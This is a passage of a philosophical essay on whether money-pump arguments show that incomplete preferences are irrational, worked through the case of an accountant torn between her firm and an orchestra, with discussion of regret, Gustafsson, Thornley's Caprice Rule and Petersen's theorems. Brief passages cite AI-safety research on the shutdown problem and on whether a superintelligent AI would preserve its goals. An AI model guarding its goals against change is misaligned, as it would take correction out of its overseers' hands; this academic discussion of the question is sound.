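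She might reply that it isn't always a mistake to pass up something better. Andreou gives this some support in *Regret, Sub-optimality, and Vagueness* (2019), arguing that a person can mourn a forgone good while still endorsing her choice. One of Andreou's cases involves a set of ever-better options. We might imagine someone who can name any whole number of dollars as her prize. Whatever number she names, she could have named a larger one, but she has to stop somewhere. In a more everyday case, a person has the vague goal of enjoying some chips without overindulging. She prefers eating one more chip to stopping, but her preferences taken together can leave her stumped about where to stop.

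These cases do show that "I chose wrongly" doesn't always follow from "I knew I could have had something better", but they don't help the accountant. She had three possible outcomes, and she preferred none of them to B or to A+. Someone naming a prize can't avoid ending with less than she could have had, but the accountant could have avoided it by leaving.

### If she did not know

Now suppose she learns about the better pay only after turning the orchestra down. Thornley considers an agent who keeps A without knowing that B would have led to A+. He doubts that it is fair to accuse this agent of pursuing a dominated strategy. He thinks that, at most, she pursues one in the same sense as he does when he doesn't buy a lottery ticket that, unknown to him, would have won.

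The comparison isn't exact. Most lottery tickets are a poor buy, so someone who buys the winning one has usually been lucky rather than wise. Joining the orchestra wouldn't have gone against any of the accountant's preferences, and she had less reason to stay than most people have to keep their money. Still, neither she nor the person without a ticket knew the fact that made the other option better. She prefers A+ and could in some sense have had it, but she wasn't wrong to keep A. If she could easily have asked about the firm's terms, she may regret not asking, but that mistake is separate from her choice to keep A.

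It is less clear whether she should feel bad. Krähmer and Stone observe that people regret even the best choices they could have made with the information they had, and call this an irrational impulse. Richardson takes a more generous view, defending Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who drives safely but hits and injures a child. We would expect him to feel regret and would think it fitting, although he did nothing wrong. Jacobson, whom she criticises, objects that the function of regret is to make people change their policies, and it can't serve that function when the harm was unforeseeable. Richardson replies that regret may have several functions or none, and that people often feel terrible and change nothing.

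Both sides can agree that the accountant made no mistake. They disagree about whether she should feel bad about losing the raise, which depends on whether an emotion can be accurate when there is nothing to learn from it.

### If she would have kept B

In a harder case, the accountant knows about both offers and correctly predicts that once she is in the orchestra, she will stay there. Was A+ still available to her?

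On one view, she should treat her later choice as fixed, like the weather. If so, leaving would have gotten her only B, which she did not prefer to A.

On the opposing view, the later choice was hers to make, because the firm would have taken her back and nobody would have stopped her from going. An option doesn't become unavailable just because she wasn't going to take it. If it did, nobody could ever turn down an available option, since whatever we turn down is something we weren't going to take.

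This seems right about most excuses of the kind. A student who doesn't enrol on a course because he would never do the reading is using one failing to excuse another. But the accountant's predicted choice, turning down A+ to keep B at node 2, would not be a failing, because she does not prefer A+ to B. Her future conduct is therefore a better excuse than the student's.

Gustafsson answers a related objection to his pump against cyclic preferences, that the agent at the first node can't make her later self carry out the plan that ends well, so passing it up doesn't count against her. He replies that his target is the structure of her preferences. He accepts that her first choice seems rational given those preferences, but says she can't secure the better plan because they are cyclic.

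This reply gives little support to the claim that the accountant should regret keeping A, because it allows a choice to be reasonable when the agent can't secure something better. The accountant also faces a different obstacle from the agent with cyclic preferences, who would prefer to abandon the good plan when the time came. She has no preference against A+ at node 2, so if anything keeps her in the orchestra, it is a habit or a tie-breaking rule.

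The two views can be partly reconciled by asking what would have happened if she had left resolved to return. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if she can follow it intentionally, so it matters whether such a resolution would have held. If it would have, her prediction came true only because she never made the resolution, and she could have had A+ by making it. Carrying it out would also have been easy, because at node 2 she would not have preferred to depart from it. Gustafsson's argument that it is irrational to stick to a plan when one prefers to depart from it would therefore not apply. In that case, her prediction doesn't excuse her, and she has as much reason to think that she chose wrongly as she would have had without it.

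Or perhaps no resolution would have lasted. At node 1 she could then foresee her later choice but do nothing about it, just as if someone else were going to make it, and it is hard to see what she did wrong by staying. She might wish she were better at keeping resolutions, but that would be what Amélie Rorty calls character regret, not regret about her choice of job.

A, the outcome of staying, is dominated only if A+ was available, which is the point in dispute. A critic might assume that it was and say she should have left anyway, because the orchestra would have given her an outcome that nothing dominates. But if A+ wasn't available, she preferred no available option to A, just as she would have preferred none to B.

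### If a coin would have decided

Suppose instead that at node 2 she would have tossed a fair coin between B and A+. Then she can say only that she might have had the raise. By staying, she gave up an even chance of A+ or B, and in the numerical model she has a gap between that gamble and A. So if we treat the toss as fixed, she doesn't prefer what she gave up to what she has.

A person who takes seriously the weighting that favours money can reasonably refuse the gamble of leaving. On that weighting, she would have gained 0.6 if the coin had landed heads and lost 2 if it had landed tails. Heads would have given her A+, which is better than A, and tails would have given her B, which is not worse than A. If A and B were equally good, it would follow that leaving could have helped her and could not have hurt. But it doesn't follow when there is a gap, because "not worse" then doesn't mean "at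 least as good".

The toss is harder to treat as fixed than a settled habit of staying put. She would have gone back to the firm if the coin had landed that way, so she can't claim she was unable to. Her preferences didn't require her to use a coin, and she could have left it in her pocket and taken A+. If she could have decided at node 1 to do that, she was never limited to an even chance, and she has good reason to think she chose wrongly. The gamble describes what she could get by leaving only if she would have tossed the coin whatever she had resolved. In that case, she should regret missing only a chance of a raise.

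### Regret at B

If she had joined the orchestra and stayed, she might have regretted that too. As a musician, she would not have preferred A+ to B, so she would have had no reason to think she had chosen wrongly between them. She could still have felt the loss of the money.

Philosophers have argued about this kind of regret mainly because it might show whether there is only one basic kind of good, as monists believe, or more than one, as pluralists do. In a reply on BEARS, an online review forum at Brown University, the pluralist Michael Stocker explains that he is asking when it is rational to regret not taking an option while still believing that one did what one should. Another contributor to BEARS sets out his argument that rational regret requires goods of different kinds. If the good you gave up is of the same kind as the greater good you chose, it has nothing that your choice lacks,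 so there is nothing to regret.

Hurka is a moderate pluralist, but he rejects the argument. Hooker (1996), reviewing the article, describes Hurka's example of a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person and ten to another. If you choose the ten, you can regret that the other person went without, even though pleasure is the only good involved, because the five units are not part of the ten. But if you can give someone either one pleasure or that same pleasure together with a second, and you give both, you can't regret withholding the first, because you haven't withheld it.

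The accountant's regret at B is warranted on either account. Love and money are different kinds of good, and her life as a musician lacks the salary she gave up. But she gained ten points of love in exchange.

By ending up at A, she gave up A+, which has everything A has plus a raise. She misses the raise and gets nothing in return. If she had taken A+, she could not have regretted missing A. Her regret doesn't depend on pluralism about value, since even a monist can regret getting less of a good when more was available. She may also regret missing the musician's life, but she might have regretted that at A+ too, because that loss comes from choosing accountancy and not from the pump.

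Getting nothing in return for A+ doesn't make regret at A stronger. On the weighting that favours money, A+ scores 2.6 more than B but only 0.6 more than A. If her regret were proportional to those differences, she would mind missing A+ over four times as much in the orchestra as at the firm. On the other weighting, B scores 1.6 more than A+. Hurka's rule of proportion assumes that each good has some degree of goodness, but for an agent with a gap there is no single answer about how A+ and B compare. She might be deeply and fittingly sorry at B but only slightly sorry at A, even though she made a mistake only in reaching A.

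Hurka suggests that we can regret missing an outcome because it would have been better in one respect, though not overall. He reports Alison McIntyre's objection that such regret rests on a kind of error, since it evaluates outcomes in the light of only some of the relevant information. Hurka isn't sure whether she is right, but he points out that her objection would count equally against pluralists. If it is sound, the musician shouldn't regret missing A+ because it would have been better for her bank balance. On Hurka's view, she could still wish for A+ simply because it would have been good. The objection doesn't affect regret at A, because the accountant prefers A+ to A all things considered.

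### Whether foreseen regret is a reason to leave

Even accurate regret may do no good. In *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, Bittner (1992) doubts that regret is reasonable, since it adds a second pain to the original harm. Richardson quotes his remark about "the self-complacency of feeling terrible and leaving it at that". The accountant's regret won't bring her the raise. But Bittner questions the value of the feeling, while Richardson asks whether it is accurate and Hurka whether it is appropriate in itself. If the accountant chose wrongly, she can admit it and look further ahead next time without feeling bad. Someone who wants to criticise her choice can therefore grant Bittner's point and rely only on the judgement that she chose wrongly.

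Suppose she is still at node 1 and foresees that she will regret staying. In the regret theory that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, people care about how their choice compares with the options they gave up, and they take this into account when they choose. As Krähmer and Stone explain, the theory predicts many choices that violate expected utility theory. These predictions depend on what people will feel, not on whether they ought to feel it. In a 1985 passage that Vravosinos quotes in *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games*, Sugden suggests that the intensity of regret may depend on how far a person blames himself for his decision, as well as on how the outcomes compare.

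Krähmer and Stone also review experiments in which people's choices suggest that they would rather not learn how the options they rejected turned out. The accountant could protect herself in the same way by never asking what the firm pays people who come back. This would give her less to feel bad about without making her choice any better.

The pain of regret could still count against staying, like any other pain. Suppose it takes the same number of points off A on both weightings, and that she expects to keep B if she leaves. She will prefer leaving only if the pain takes off at least 2 points, so that A no longer beats B on the weighting that favours money. Missing the raise loses her only 0.6 points on that weighting, so the pain would have to be more than three times as great as the loss, which is out of proportion by Hurka's standard. A person might suffer that much, and it would be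 sensible to take it into account, but she would be leaving to avoid an excessive reaction.

If her regret would be warranted, it is because she could have had A+ and preferred it to A. She already has that reason at node 1. Foreseeing warranted regret may help her notice the reason if she had overlooked it, but apart from the pain of the regret, it doesn't give her a new one. If she added the warranted regret to her original reason, she would be counting the same raise twice.

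Foreseen regret can also help people keep to their intentions. Richardson cites Michael Bratman's view that someone who has resolved to give up smoking, and expects to regret smoking, thereby has a reason not to smoke. This would not help the accountant much if she left the firm resolved to return. Looking back from the orchestra, she would not prefer A+ to what she had, so she has no reason to expect to regret staying there.

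## Judging whether the regret shows that preferences must be complete

The accountant has the strongest grounds for regret if she knew about both offers and could have left the firm intending to return. Suppose that was her situation and she stayed anyway. Someone who thinks that rational preferences must be complete might build on her regret like this:

1. Because she has a gap between A and B, she may keep A at node 1.
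2. She knows that she can reach A+ by taking B.
3. If she keeps A, she has good reason to regret it, since she prefers A+.
4. If she has good reason to regret it, she has been irrational in some way.
5. The irrationality lies in her preferences.
6. To remove it, she has to complete them.

To reach a conclusion about everyone, the argument also needs the principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation. The same pump works for any gap that remains when one option is made slightly worse. We can call the worsened version A and the original A+, and the other option is the third that the pump requires.

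Whether her regret shows that her preferences are irrational depends largely on what "may" means in the first premise. If it means that keeping A is rationally permissible, all things considered, then she made no mistake at node 1 and has no reason to think she chose wrongly. She can still be sorry that she lacks the raise without being irrational. If "may" means only that she prefers neither of the two jobs on offer to the other, she can have good reason to think she chose wrongly. But then the simplest explanation is that she should have taken B, and her preferences might be fine.

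### The case for blaming her preferences

A defender of Completeness needs a reason to think that ending at A is irrational and that the choice to stay did not make it irrational. The principles in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* are the best basis for such a reason.

His Principle of Unexploitability, which forbids knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free, doesn't cover the accountant, because she pays nobody. It does cover a version of the story in which she already earns the higher salary, and so starts with A+. A recruiter plans to offer her the orchestra job tomorrow, but says he won't if she pays him the value of the raise today. If she pays, she ends with A, and if she refuses, she will choose tomorrow between A+ and B. The tree and the three outcomes are the same as in the original story, but she now gets A+ by refusing every offer and A by paying, so the principle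 forbids her to pay. If what she may rationally do depends only on the tree and on her preferences over final outcomes, it is also irrational for her to keep A in the original story.

The Principle of Rational Decomposition then helps to locate the mistake. According to this principle, an irrational series of choices must involve an irrational choice, belief or preference. Gustafsson defends the principle by arguing that nobody can choose outside time. If every belief, preference and choice were rational at every moment, there would be no moment at which the agent could obey a ban on the series as a whole. If she could obey it by refusing the last step, then completing the series would be an irrational choice, as the principle predicts.

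The accountant's beliefs are true and well supported, so the fault must lie in her choice or her preferences. A defender can argue that her choice was rational, since at node 1 she turned down only B, which she did not prefer to A, and that the fault therefore lies in her preferences. This would explain how she could go wrong without ever choosing the less preferred of two options, and also when she went wrong, since a person with irrational preferences violates a requirement of rationality for as long as she has them.

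Gustafsson blames preferences in this way when he discusses cycles. In the professor's case, he blames her cyclic preferences rather than her decision to pay the dean at the start.

### Whether she had an innocent way out

The professor has no such way out. Paying the dean violates Unexploitability, and refusing to pay goes against a strict preference. Since she would do something wrong either way, it makes sense to blame the preferences that put her in that position.

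The accountant can take B without acting against any of her preferences. The pump is non-forcing, so the principle that preferences are irrational if they force an agent into irrationality doesn't apply to hers.

One could strengthen that principle to condemn preferences that merely leave an agent free to do something irrational. This has some appeal, because it seems wrong for a rational person to need luck to avoid a bad outcome. No one with complete, transitive preferences and trustworthy foresight is free to end at A. But the stronger principle applies to the accountant only if rationality leaves her free to keep A, and the defender has just argued that rationality forbids it. In the souring pump, we can at least ask how two acceptable choices add up to an unacceptable series. The accountant's plan is a single choice, so if following the plan is irrational, so is making the choice.

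Gustafsson argues for Completeness with a longer, forcing pump rather than a two-step one. In the souring pump, he blames the first trade.

### Whether short-sightedness is to blame

We can also look for what causes the loss by changing the accountant's preferences and her way of choosing separately. In this table, "foresight" means precautionary backward induction.

| Preferences | Outcome with myopic choice | Outcome with foresight |
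|---|---|---|
| A+ ≻ A, with gaps between B and both | A, B or A+ | B or A+ |
| A+ ≻ A ≻ B | A | A+ |

An agent can avoid A despite having both preference gaps, and can be certain to end at A without having either. The agents who end at A all judge node 1 as though nothing came after it.

A defender of the argument can answer that short-sightedness is a separate fault, and that correcting it helps an agent with complete preferences more than one whose preferences have gaps. Ordinary backward induction is enough to get the first agent to A+. The second also needs a further rule, such as precaution, because the gaps leave unsettled what she would do at node 2.

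This is true, but it doesn't show that the gaps are a fault. Someone with two part-time jobs has to check her diary more carefully than someone with one. If she misses a shift, her second job is part of the explanation, but her mistake was not checking. Besides, the accountant regrets A because she prefers A+, and she already ranks those two. It would take a further argument to show that she should also rank accountancy against music.

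The example of the two parents in danger is some evidence that her preferences needn't be complete. Bales and colleagues accept that people with incomplete preferences are open to money pumps, but suggest that making plans or taking past choices into account might protect them. Anyone who finds the example convincing has more reason to fault her choice at node 1 than her preferences.

### Whether a bad series needs a bad moment

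The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that the requirements of rationality apply to what a person is like at each moment. He uses the term "diachronic tragedy" for cases in which someone's attitudes lead her through one series of actions when she would have preferred another. On his view, she need not be irrational, because the whole preferred series may never have been an option she could choose. At node 1 the accountant can stay or leave, but she can't yet go back to the firm. So her preferences and her choice may both have been rational.

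Gustafsson partly agrees, since the Principle of Rational Decomposition also requires an irrational series to involve something irrational at a particular time. But Hedden finds nothing wrong at any moment and concludes that the series is not irrational. Gustafsson instead starts by assuming that paying for what one could have kept is irrational, then looks for the moment when the agent went wrong.

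The best reply to Hedden is that the accountant already has beliefs at node 1 about what she will do at node 2, so judging her at that moment alone still takes the future into account. If she thinks a return to the firm is likely enough (above 10/13 in the numerical model), she prefers leaving to staying. Staying then goes against her preferences at that moment, so Hedden's view doesn't excuse her. If she thinks a return is less likely, and can do nothing about it, staying may be reasonable, but then she has little to reproach herself for. The only mistake is her choice in the first case, so neither case gives us a reason to think that her preferences were irrational.

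### Whether the loss is the right kind of reason

Suppose a billionaire will pay you a fortune if you come to prefer drinking mud to drinking tea. You now have a reason to acquire that preference, perhaps by hypnosis, but the money doesn't affect which drink is better. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason for a preference. The accountant's raise looks similar. The risk of missing it might make her wish she ranked A and B, but it doesn't show how a life in accountancy compares with one in music.

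Gustafsson avoids this objection by denying that his pumps are about usefulness. His argument against cyclic preferences is not meant to show that they are likely to have bad effects, or that acyclic ones are useful. For him, the professor's loss matters because it reveals a conflict between her preferences and a requirement of rationality, and that conflict would exist even if she never met a dean.

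That is a good reply for the money pump against cyclic preferences, but it doesn't work for the sweetening pump. The accountant can satisfy both her preferences and the requirement to avoid A by taking B. To treat her loss as a symptom of irrational preferences, a defender of the pump would need a case in which she can't satisfy both.

The defender could instead treat the loss as a practical disadvantage of having gaps in preferences. Its importance then depends on how likely she is to get such offers, how much she stands to lose, and whether she could avoid the loss more easily without filling the gaps. Here she stands to lose only a small raise. She could avoid missing it by settling how much love is worth in money for every choice she will ever face, but it would be easier to look one step ahead before turning down the orchestra.

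### What completing her preferences would achieve

The accountant would not have to list every possible pair of outcomes to complete her preferences. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than the sum of every pair, and he thinks Completeness is no less feasible. The accountant could satisfy it by adopting a fixed weighting of love against money.

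If she weights money at m and love at 1 − m, then A scores 10m, A+ scores 11m and B scores 10(1 − m). Any m from 0.4 to 0.6 preserves her existing preferences, because an option that scores higher under both of her original weightings also scores higher under every weighting in between. She ranks A above B if m is more than 0.5, and B above A+ if m is less than 10/21, or about 0.476.

| Weight on money | Ranking | Outcome with foresight |
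|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (weighting 1) | A+ ≻ A ≻ B | A+ |
| 0.5 | A+ ≻ A ∼ B | A+ |
| 0.48 | A+ ≻ B ≻ A | A+ |
| 0.4 (weighting 2) | B ≻ A+ ≻ A | B |

Completing her preferences is therefore enough to avoid A if she also looks ahead. Without foresight, completing them could make matters worse, because a myopic accountant who adopts weighting 1 will certainly keep A.

Thornley makes a related point about a designer who chooses the preferences of a myopic agent. The agent is equally likely to face either of two pumps. In one, it misses A+ if it chooses A, and in the other it misses B+, an improved B, if it chooses B. If it chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability

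0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

Giving the agent a preference between A and B changes p, but the risk stays at one half. If the pump with A+ has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the designer can reduce the risk to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. But the reason for preferring B would then be that the pump with A+ is more common, which has nothing to do with the merits of A and B.

An agent with foresight does not need to complete its preferences either. Wentworth and Lorell claim in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy. Their pizza committee follows one, but only because its members veto short-sightedly. Sami Petersen disputes their claim in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and presents theorems about how agents can keep their preferences incomplete without following dominated strategies. Thornley agrees in *The shutdown problem* that completing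 one's preferences is one way to avoid such strategies, but not the only one.

### Which ranking she should adopt

Suppose she decides to complete her preferences anyway. Her regret at A gives her no reason to adopt one of her original weightings over the other, because A+ is better than A on both, and either would keep her from ending at A. The weightings differ on whether A+ is better than B, and she can't settle that by considering how much she would regret missing a raise.

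In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that economists make a mistake when they measure someone's welfare by the consistent preferences that the person ought to have. She imagines a renter choosing between a small, tasteful flat with a short commute and a large, tacky one near nature. Even if expected utility theory is right that the renter ought to have a complete ranking, the theory and her present attitudes may leave open which one. Until she has settled on a ranking, there may be no fact about which flat is better for her by her own lights. A careers adviser would make the same mistake if he told the accountant that she must really prefer A+ to B because a rational person would have some ranking of the two.

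A defender of Completeness can accept all of this. A rule that everyone must drive on the same side of the road can be a good one even if nothing favours the left over the right. Likewise, rationality might require the accountant to adopt some ranking and leave the details to her. So the arbitrariness of the ranking doesn't refute Completeness, but it does make the advice to complete one's preferences less helpful than it sounds.

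### Whether she has a reason to keep the gap

Timothy Luke Williamson, a decision theorist at Columbia University (not the Oxford logician of a similar name), argues that agents often lose something by picking a ranking arbitrarily. As Thornley reports the argument, agents with gaps in their preferences will often prefer to keep them, because turning a gap into a preference would lead them to choose between other options in ways that look bad from their present point of view. Thornley wrote that the short version of the argument had not convinced him and that he had not yet read the longer one.

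His doubt is easy to understand if we consider only A, B and A+. The accountant has a reason to resist if someone tries to reverse her preference for A+ over A, because she would then choose A, which she now thinks is worse than A+. If someone gave her a preference for A over B, she would choose A over B, and she has no present objection to that. Thornley therefore suggests in *The shutdown problem* that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their strict preferences but apparently none to keep their gaps.

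Gambles may be different. In a choice adapted from Bales and colleagues, the accountant can have A+ however a fair coin lands, or she can have A on heads and B on tails. On heads A+ is better, and on tails she prefers neither outcome. Bales and colleagues find it intuitive that she must take the certain A+. They suggest a principle called Strong Competitiveness, under which one must choose an option that is never worse than any alternative, however things turn out, if there is one. But if she adopts weighting 2, A+ scores 4.4 and the gamble has an expected score of 5, so she takes the gamble. If she accepts Strong Competitiveness before adopting weighting 2, she can foresee that the weighting would lead her to choose badly.

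Other weightings lead to the same trouble in other cases. Let B+ be the musician's career with a money score of 1. On weighting 1, B+ scores 4.6, so she would turn it down for an even chance of A or B. Equal weights avoid both mistakes, but they lead to a similar one if B has a money score of 3. She would still have a gap between this better-paid B and A+, but on equal weights the gamble would score 5.75 and A+ would score 5.5, so she would turn down A+ for the gamble.

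This is only one way Williamson's conclusion might be true, and it depends on Strong Competitiveness. If the accountant instead compares gambles by their expected scores on both weightings, she has a gap between the certain A+ and the gamble, so she doesn't currently disprefer taking the gamble. If she then adopts any weighting between her original two, she will never choose, in a single decision, something she currently disprefers. Whether she has a reason to keep her gaps therefore depends on how her preferences extend to risk.

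*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper about whether a superintelligent AI would protect its goals, denies that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals as a means of achieving them. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the change isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent still has. If that's right, the accountant might not be irrational to complete her preferences, even if she could foresee that this would lead to choices she now thinks bad. But she could still deny that she has to complete them, because she can avoid A without doing so.

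### Completeness compared with transitivity

Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, accepts that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps, but argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness. He also claims that any plausible decision theory for such agents will violate transitivity if it obeys his Never Worse Principle, under which you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative.

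We can see the conflict by supposing that a coin toss determines what each of three contracts is worth to the accountant.

| Contract | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A+ | B+ |
| Right | B | A |
| Plain | A | B |

Left is better than Plain however the coin lands, so she prefers Left to Plain. Plain and Right each give her an even chance of A or B, so she is indifferent between them. By transitivity, she should prefer Left to Right. But on heads Left gives A+ and Right gives B, on tails Left gives B+ and Right gives A, and she has a gap between the two outcomes in each case. Right is therefore never worse than Left, so under the Never Worse Principle she shouldn't prefer Left to Right.

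She could keep transitivity by giving up the Never Worse Principle. If she compares expected scores on both weightings, she prefers Left to Right, because Left scores 5.6 on weighting 1 and 5.4 on weighting 2, while Right scores 5 on each. If she keeps the principle instead, her preferences are intransitive but not cyclic, so she is not in the professor's position. Someone could lead her from Right to Plain, charge her a little to move to Left, and then lead her back to Right, but she would strictly prefer only the move to Left. This pump doesn't force her any more than the one Bales and colleagues describe against gaps, so if the pump for transitivity is more serious in such cases, it must be for some other reason.

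Doody's comparison also matters for the evidence that people have preference gaps. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, argues that small improvements can't refute Completeness without an independent reason to prefer transitivity to Completeness as a constraint on rational preferences. Without one, someone who starts from Completeness can run the argument in reverse and conclude that transitivity fails. If Doody is right, the money pumps provide that reason, because they are a greater threat to a person who can't satisfy both axioms if that person gives up transitivity.

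## Avoiding A while keeping the gap

The accountant can avoid A without deciding how A compares with B, but she needs a rule for choosing among sequences of trades. Thornley proposed one in 2023 in reply to Wentworth and Lorell. He called it the Caprice Rule, after the philosopher Brian Weatherson's rule for people with several probability functions. Thornley's rule has two steps.

1. Exclude a sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to an outcome that scores at least as high on all of your utility functions and higher on at least one.
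2. Choose freely among the remaining sequences.

The accountant's two weightings count as her utility functions. For the souring pump, suppose the firm would take her back at a money score of 9.

| Pump | Sequence | Outcome | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetening | Stay | A | 6 | 4 | No, A+ scores higher on both |
| Sweetening | Leave | B | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Sweetening | Leave and return | A+ | 6.6 | 4.4 | Yes |
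| Souring | Stay | A | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Souring | Leave | B | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Souring | Leave and return | A- | 5.4 | 3.6 | No, A scores higher on both |

In the sweetening pump she has to leave the firm, and she may then stay in the orchestra or go back. In the souring pump she may stay or leave, but if she leaves, she has to keep B. She can follow the rule without ranking accountancy against music, because it excludes a sequence only when she already prefers the outcome of another.

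### Looking ahead and looking back

Thornley draws two policies from the rule:

- If you will be able to settle on some option, do not settle instead on anything you strictly disprefer to it.
- If you have turned down some option, do not settle later on anything you strictly disprefer to it.

The forward-looking policy is enough for the sweetening pump, because at node 1 the accountant can still get A+ and so doesn't settle for A. In the souring pump she needs the backward-looking policy. At node 2 she has a gap between B and A-, and her only reason against A- is that she turned down A, which she can no longer get.

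This makes the backward-looking policy much more controversial. Suppose two musicians in the same orchestra have the same preferences, and a firm offers each an accountancy job with a money score of 9. One gave up A to join the orchestra, and the other came straight from music college. The policy forbids the former accountant to accept but allows the music graduate to. According to Decision-Tree Separability, which *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on throughout, the offer must have the same rational status for both, because they can reach the same outcomes from this point.

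The forward-looking policy does not have this problem because it considers only outcomes the agent can still reach. So someone who accepts Separability can still avoid A in the sweetening pump. The backward-looking policy matters for the more ambitious claim that an agent can keep all her gaps and never end up with less than she could have had.

### Thornley's proof

Thornley argues that the backward-looking policy never requires an agent to act against a strict preference. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which trades she will be offered, and that she can use backward induction. Suppose she can take X at node 1 or go on to node 2, where she can take Y or Z. If she goes on, she has turned down X, so the policy forbids her from taking anything she likes less than X.

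1. She could foresee what node 2 would offer, so she would not have gone on if she liked both Y and Z less than X. There is therefore at least one of them that she does not disprefer to X.
2. Suppose that the policy nevertheless makes her act against a strict preference. Then it must forbid one option, say Y, because X ≻ Y, and leave her with Z even though Y ≻ Z.
3. By transitivity, X ≻ Z.
4. She therefore likes both Y and Z less than X, which contradicts the first step.

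The proof depends on the agent knowing what node 2 will offer. If she didn't know, she might find that both options there are worse than X, and the policy would forbid both. Thornley would blame any loss on her ignorance. For the same reason, nobody should apply the policy as it stands to a whole life. A person who once turned down a good job and unexpectedly finds herself out of work should not have to refuse every job worse than that one.

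Transitivity matters too. Suppose X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, but the agent has a gap between X and Z. The first step would still hold, because she does not prefer X to Z. But the policy would forbid Y and make her take Z, even though she prefers Y.

Thornley says the proof extends easily to larger trees. It does, provided the agent considers everything she has turned down, not only the latest offer. Suppose she has turned down X₁ and is considering whether to turn down X₂ too, which would leave her with a choice between Y and Z. She prefers X₁ to Y and X₂ to Z, and has gaps between all the other pairs. If she considers only X₂, she may turn it down, because Y is not worse than X₂. But the policy then forbids both remaining options, Y because she turned down X₁ and Z because she turned down X₂.

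The Caprice Rule keeps her out of this position. It excludes every sequence that ends in Y or Z, so she stops at X₁ or X₂. It also never makes her act against a strict preference. The rule would already have excluded the outcome she was heading for if she preferred another one she could still reach.

### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves more general results about a similar rule. He starts from Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). To follow it, you first eliminate every option to which you strictly prefer another. You then eliminate any option that you regard as exactly as good as one you have eliminated, and continue until you can eliminate no more. Bradley shows that this always leaves at least one option if and only if your preferences are Suzumura-consistent.

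If her preferences are also transitive, the second step removes no further options. An agent who prefers Z to Y and is indifferent between Y and X also prefers Z to X, so she has already eliminated X in the first step. Strong Maximality is therefore the same as the Maximization Rule for the accountant.

Petersen's own rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. An agent may follow a plan from a given node if it meets two conditions:

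- it is acceptable at that node under Strong Maximality;
- no other plan that is acceptable there was more choiceworthy earlier.

At node 2 of the souring pump, keeping B and taking A- both meet the first condition. But at node 1, planning to end with B was acceptable but planning to end with A- was not, so the second condition excludes A-. Petersen calls this second condition a partial tie-breaker, since it is used only to choose among plans that the agent's current preferences allow.

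He calls an agent invulnerable if she never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. His main results need different assumptions.

- An agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences who follows Strong Maximality is immune to forcing pumps when there is no uncertainty, even if she is myopic.
- If she chooses among whole plans by Dynamic Strong Maximality, again without uncertainty, she accepts a plan at an earlier node if and only if she accepts the rest of it at a later node along the way. She therefore always ends with an outcome that was acceptable at the start.
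- The same agreement between earlier and later nodes holds when chance events intervene, given three further conditions. She must evaluate a plan by what it would have her do after each possible event, her preferences must stay stable, and the probability of an event must not depend on what she plans to do after it.
- If she uses backward induction instead of choosing among whole plans, she can do without the condition on probabilities.

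The second result is the easiest to understand. If a plan is acceptable at the start, it stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, because she loses some alternatives and gains none. Conversely, if the rest of a plan is acceptable at a later node, the whole plan was acceptable at the start. The agent reached that node by following an acceptable plan, so at least one way of continuing was acceptable from the start, and the second condition then excludes any that was not.

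For backward induction, Petersen uses a procedure from Wlodek Rabinowicz that deals with gaps at later nodes. The agent splits the problem into versions that each assume a different permissible later choice, solves them separately, and then compares the solutions. In the sweetening pump, the version where the accountant keeps B at node 2 allows A or B, and the version where she takes A+ allows only A+. When she compares A, B and A+, she rejects A.

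This works for the accountant because her preferences are transitive. Petersen shows that splitting combined with Strong Maximality does not protect every Suzumura-consistent agent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, prefers Z to Y, and has a gap between X and Z. X is acceptable against Y alone and against Z alone, but not when all three are available, because she eliminates Y and then X with it. A procedure that compares a few options at a time can therefore miss a reason to reject X. Dynamic Strong Maximality corrects this by checking what was acceptable earlier.

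The theorems don't show that an agent would be irrational to break the rule, and Gustafsson denies that she would be.

### Why should a lost option matter?

Replying to a proposal of this kind on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson objects that agents at node 2 have no reason to rule out A-, even if they remember what they turned down. Neither available option is better than A-, and it no longer matters that they could once have had A. A is a sunk cost, like the price of a concert ticket for someone deciding whether to go out in the rain.

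The backward-looking policy is a form of resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan even when one would have chosen differently without it. This can be hard to defend. If the professor with cyclic preferences sticks to a plan to refuse all the dean's offers, she must refuse a post she prefers to the one she has. Thornley points out that an agent with gaps never has to do this, because she uses her plan only to decide between options when she prefers neither.

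Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach, under which an agent follows her plan as long as she does not prefer to depart from it. He accepts that this approach doesn't make the agent act against her preferences. But he can't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan, because the accountant's only reason to reject A- was that she could have A instead.

Thornley also says that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Separability only if we treat the approach as a requirement of rationality. The accountant might be in the habit of keeping to her plans when she has no preference against them. She would then never end at A-, though it would not be irrational for her to break the habit and do so. This is enough to support Thornley's main claim, that capable artificial agents could have incomplete preferences without pursuing dominated strategies, but it does not refute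 Gustafsson, who wants to know which choice or preference is at fault when someone does end at A-.

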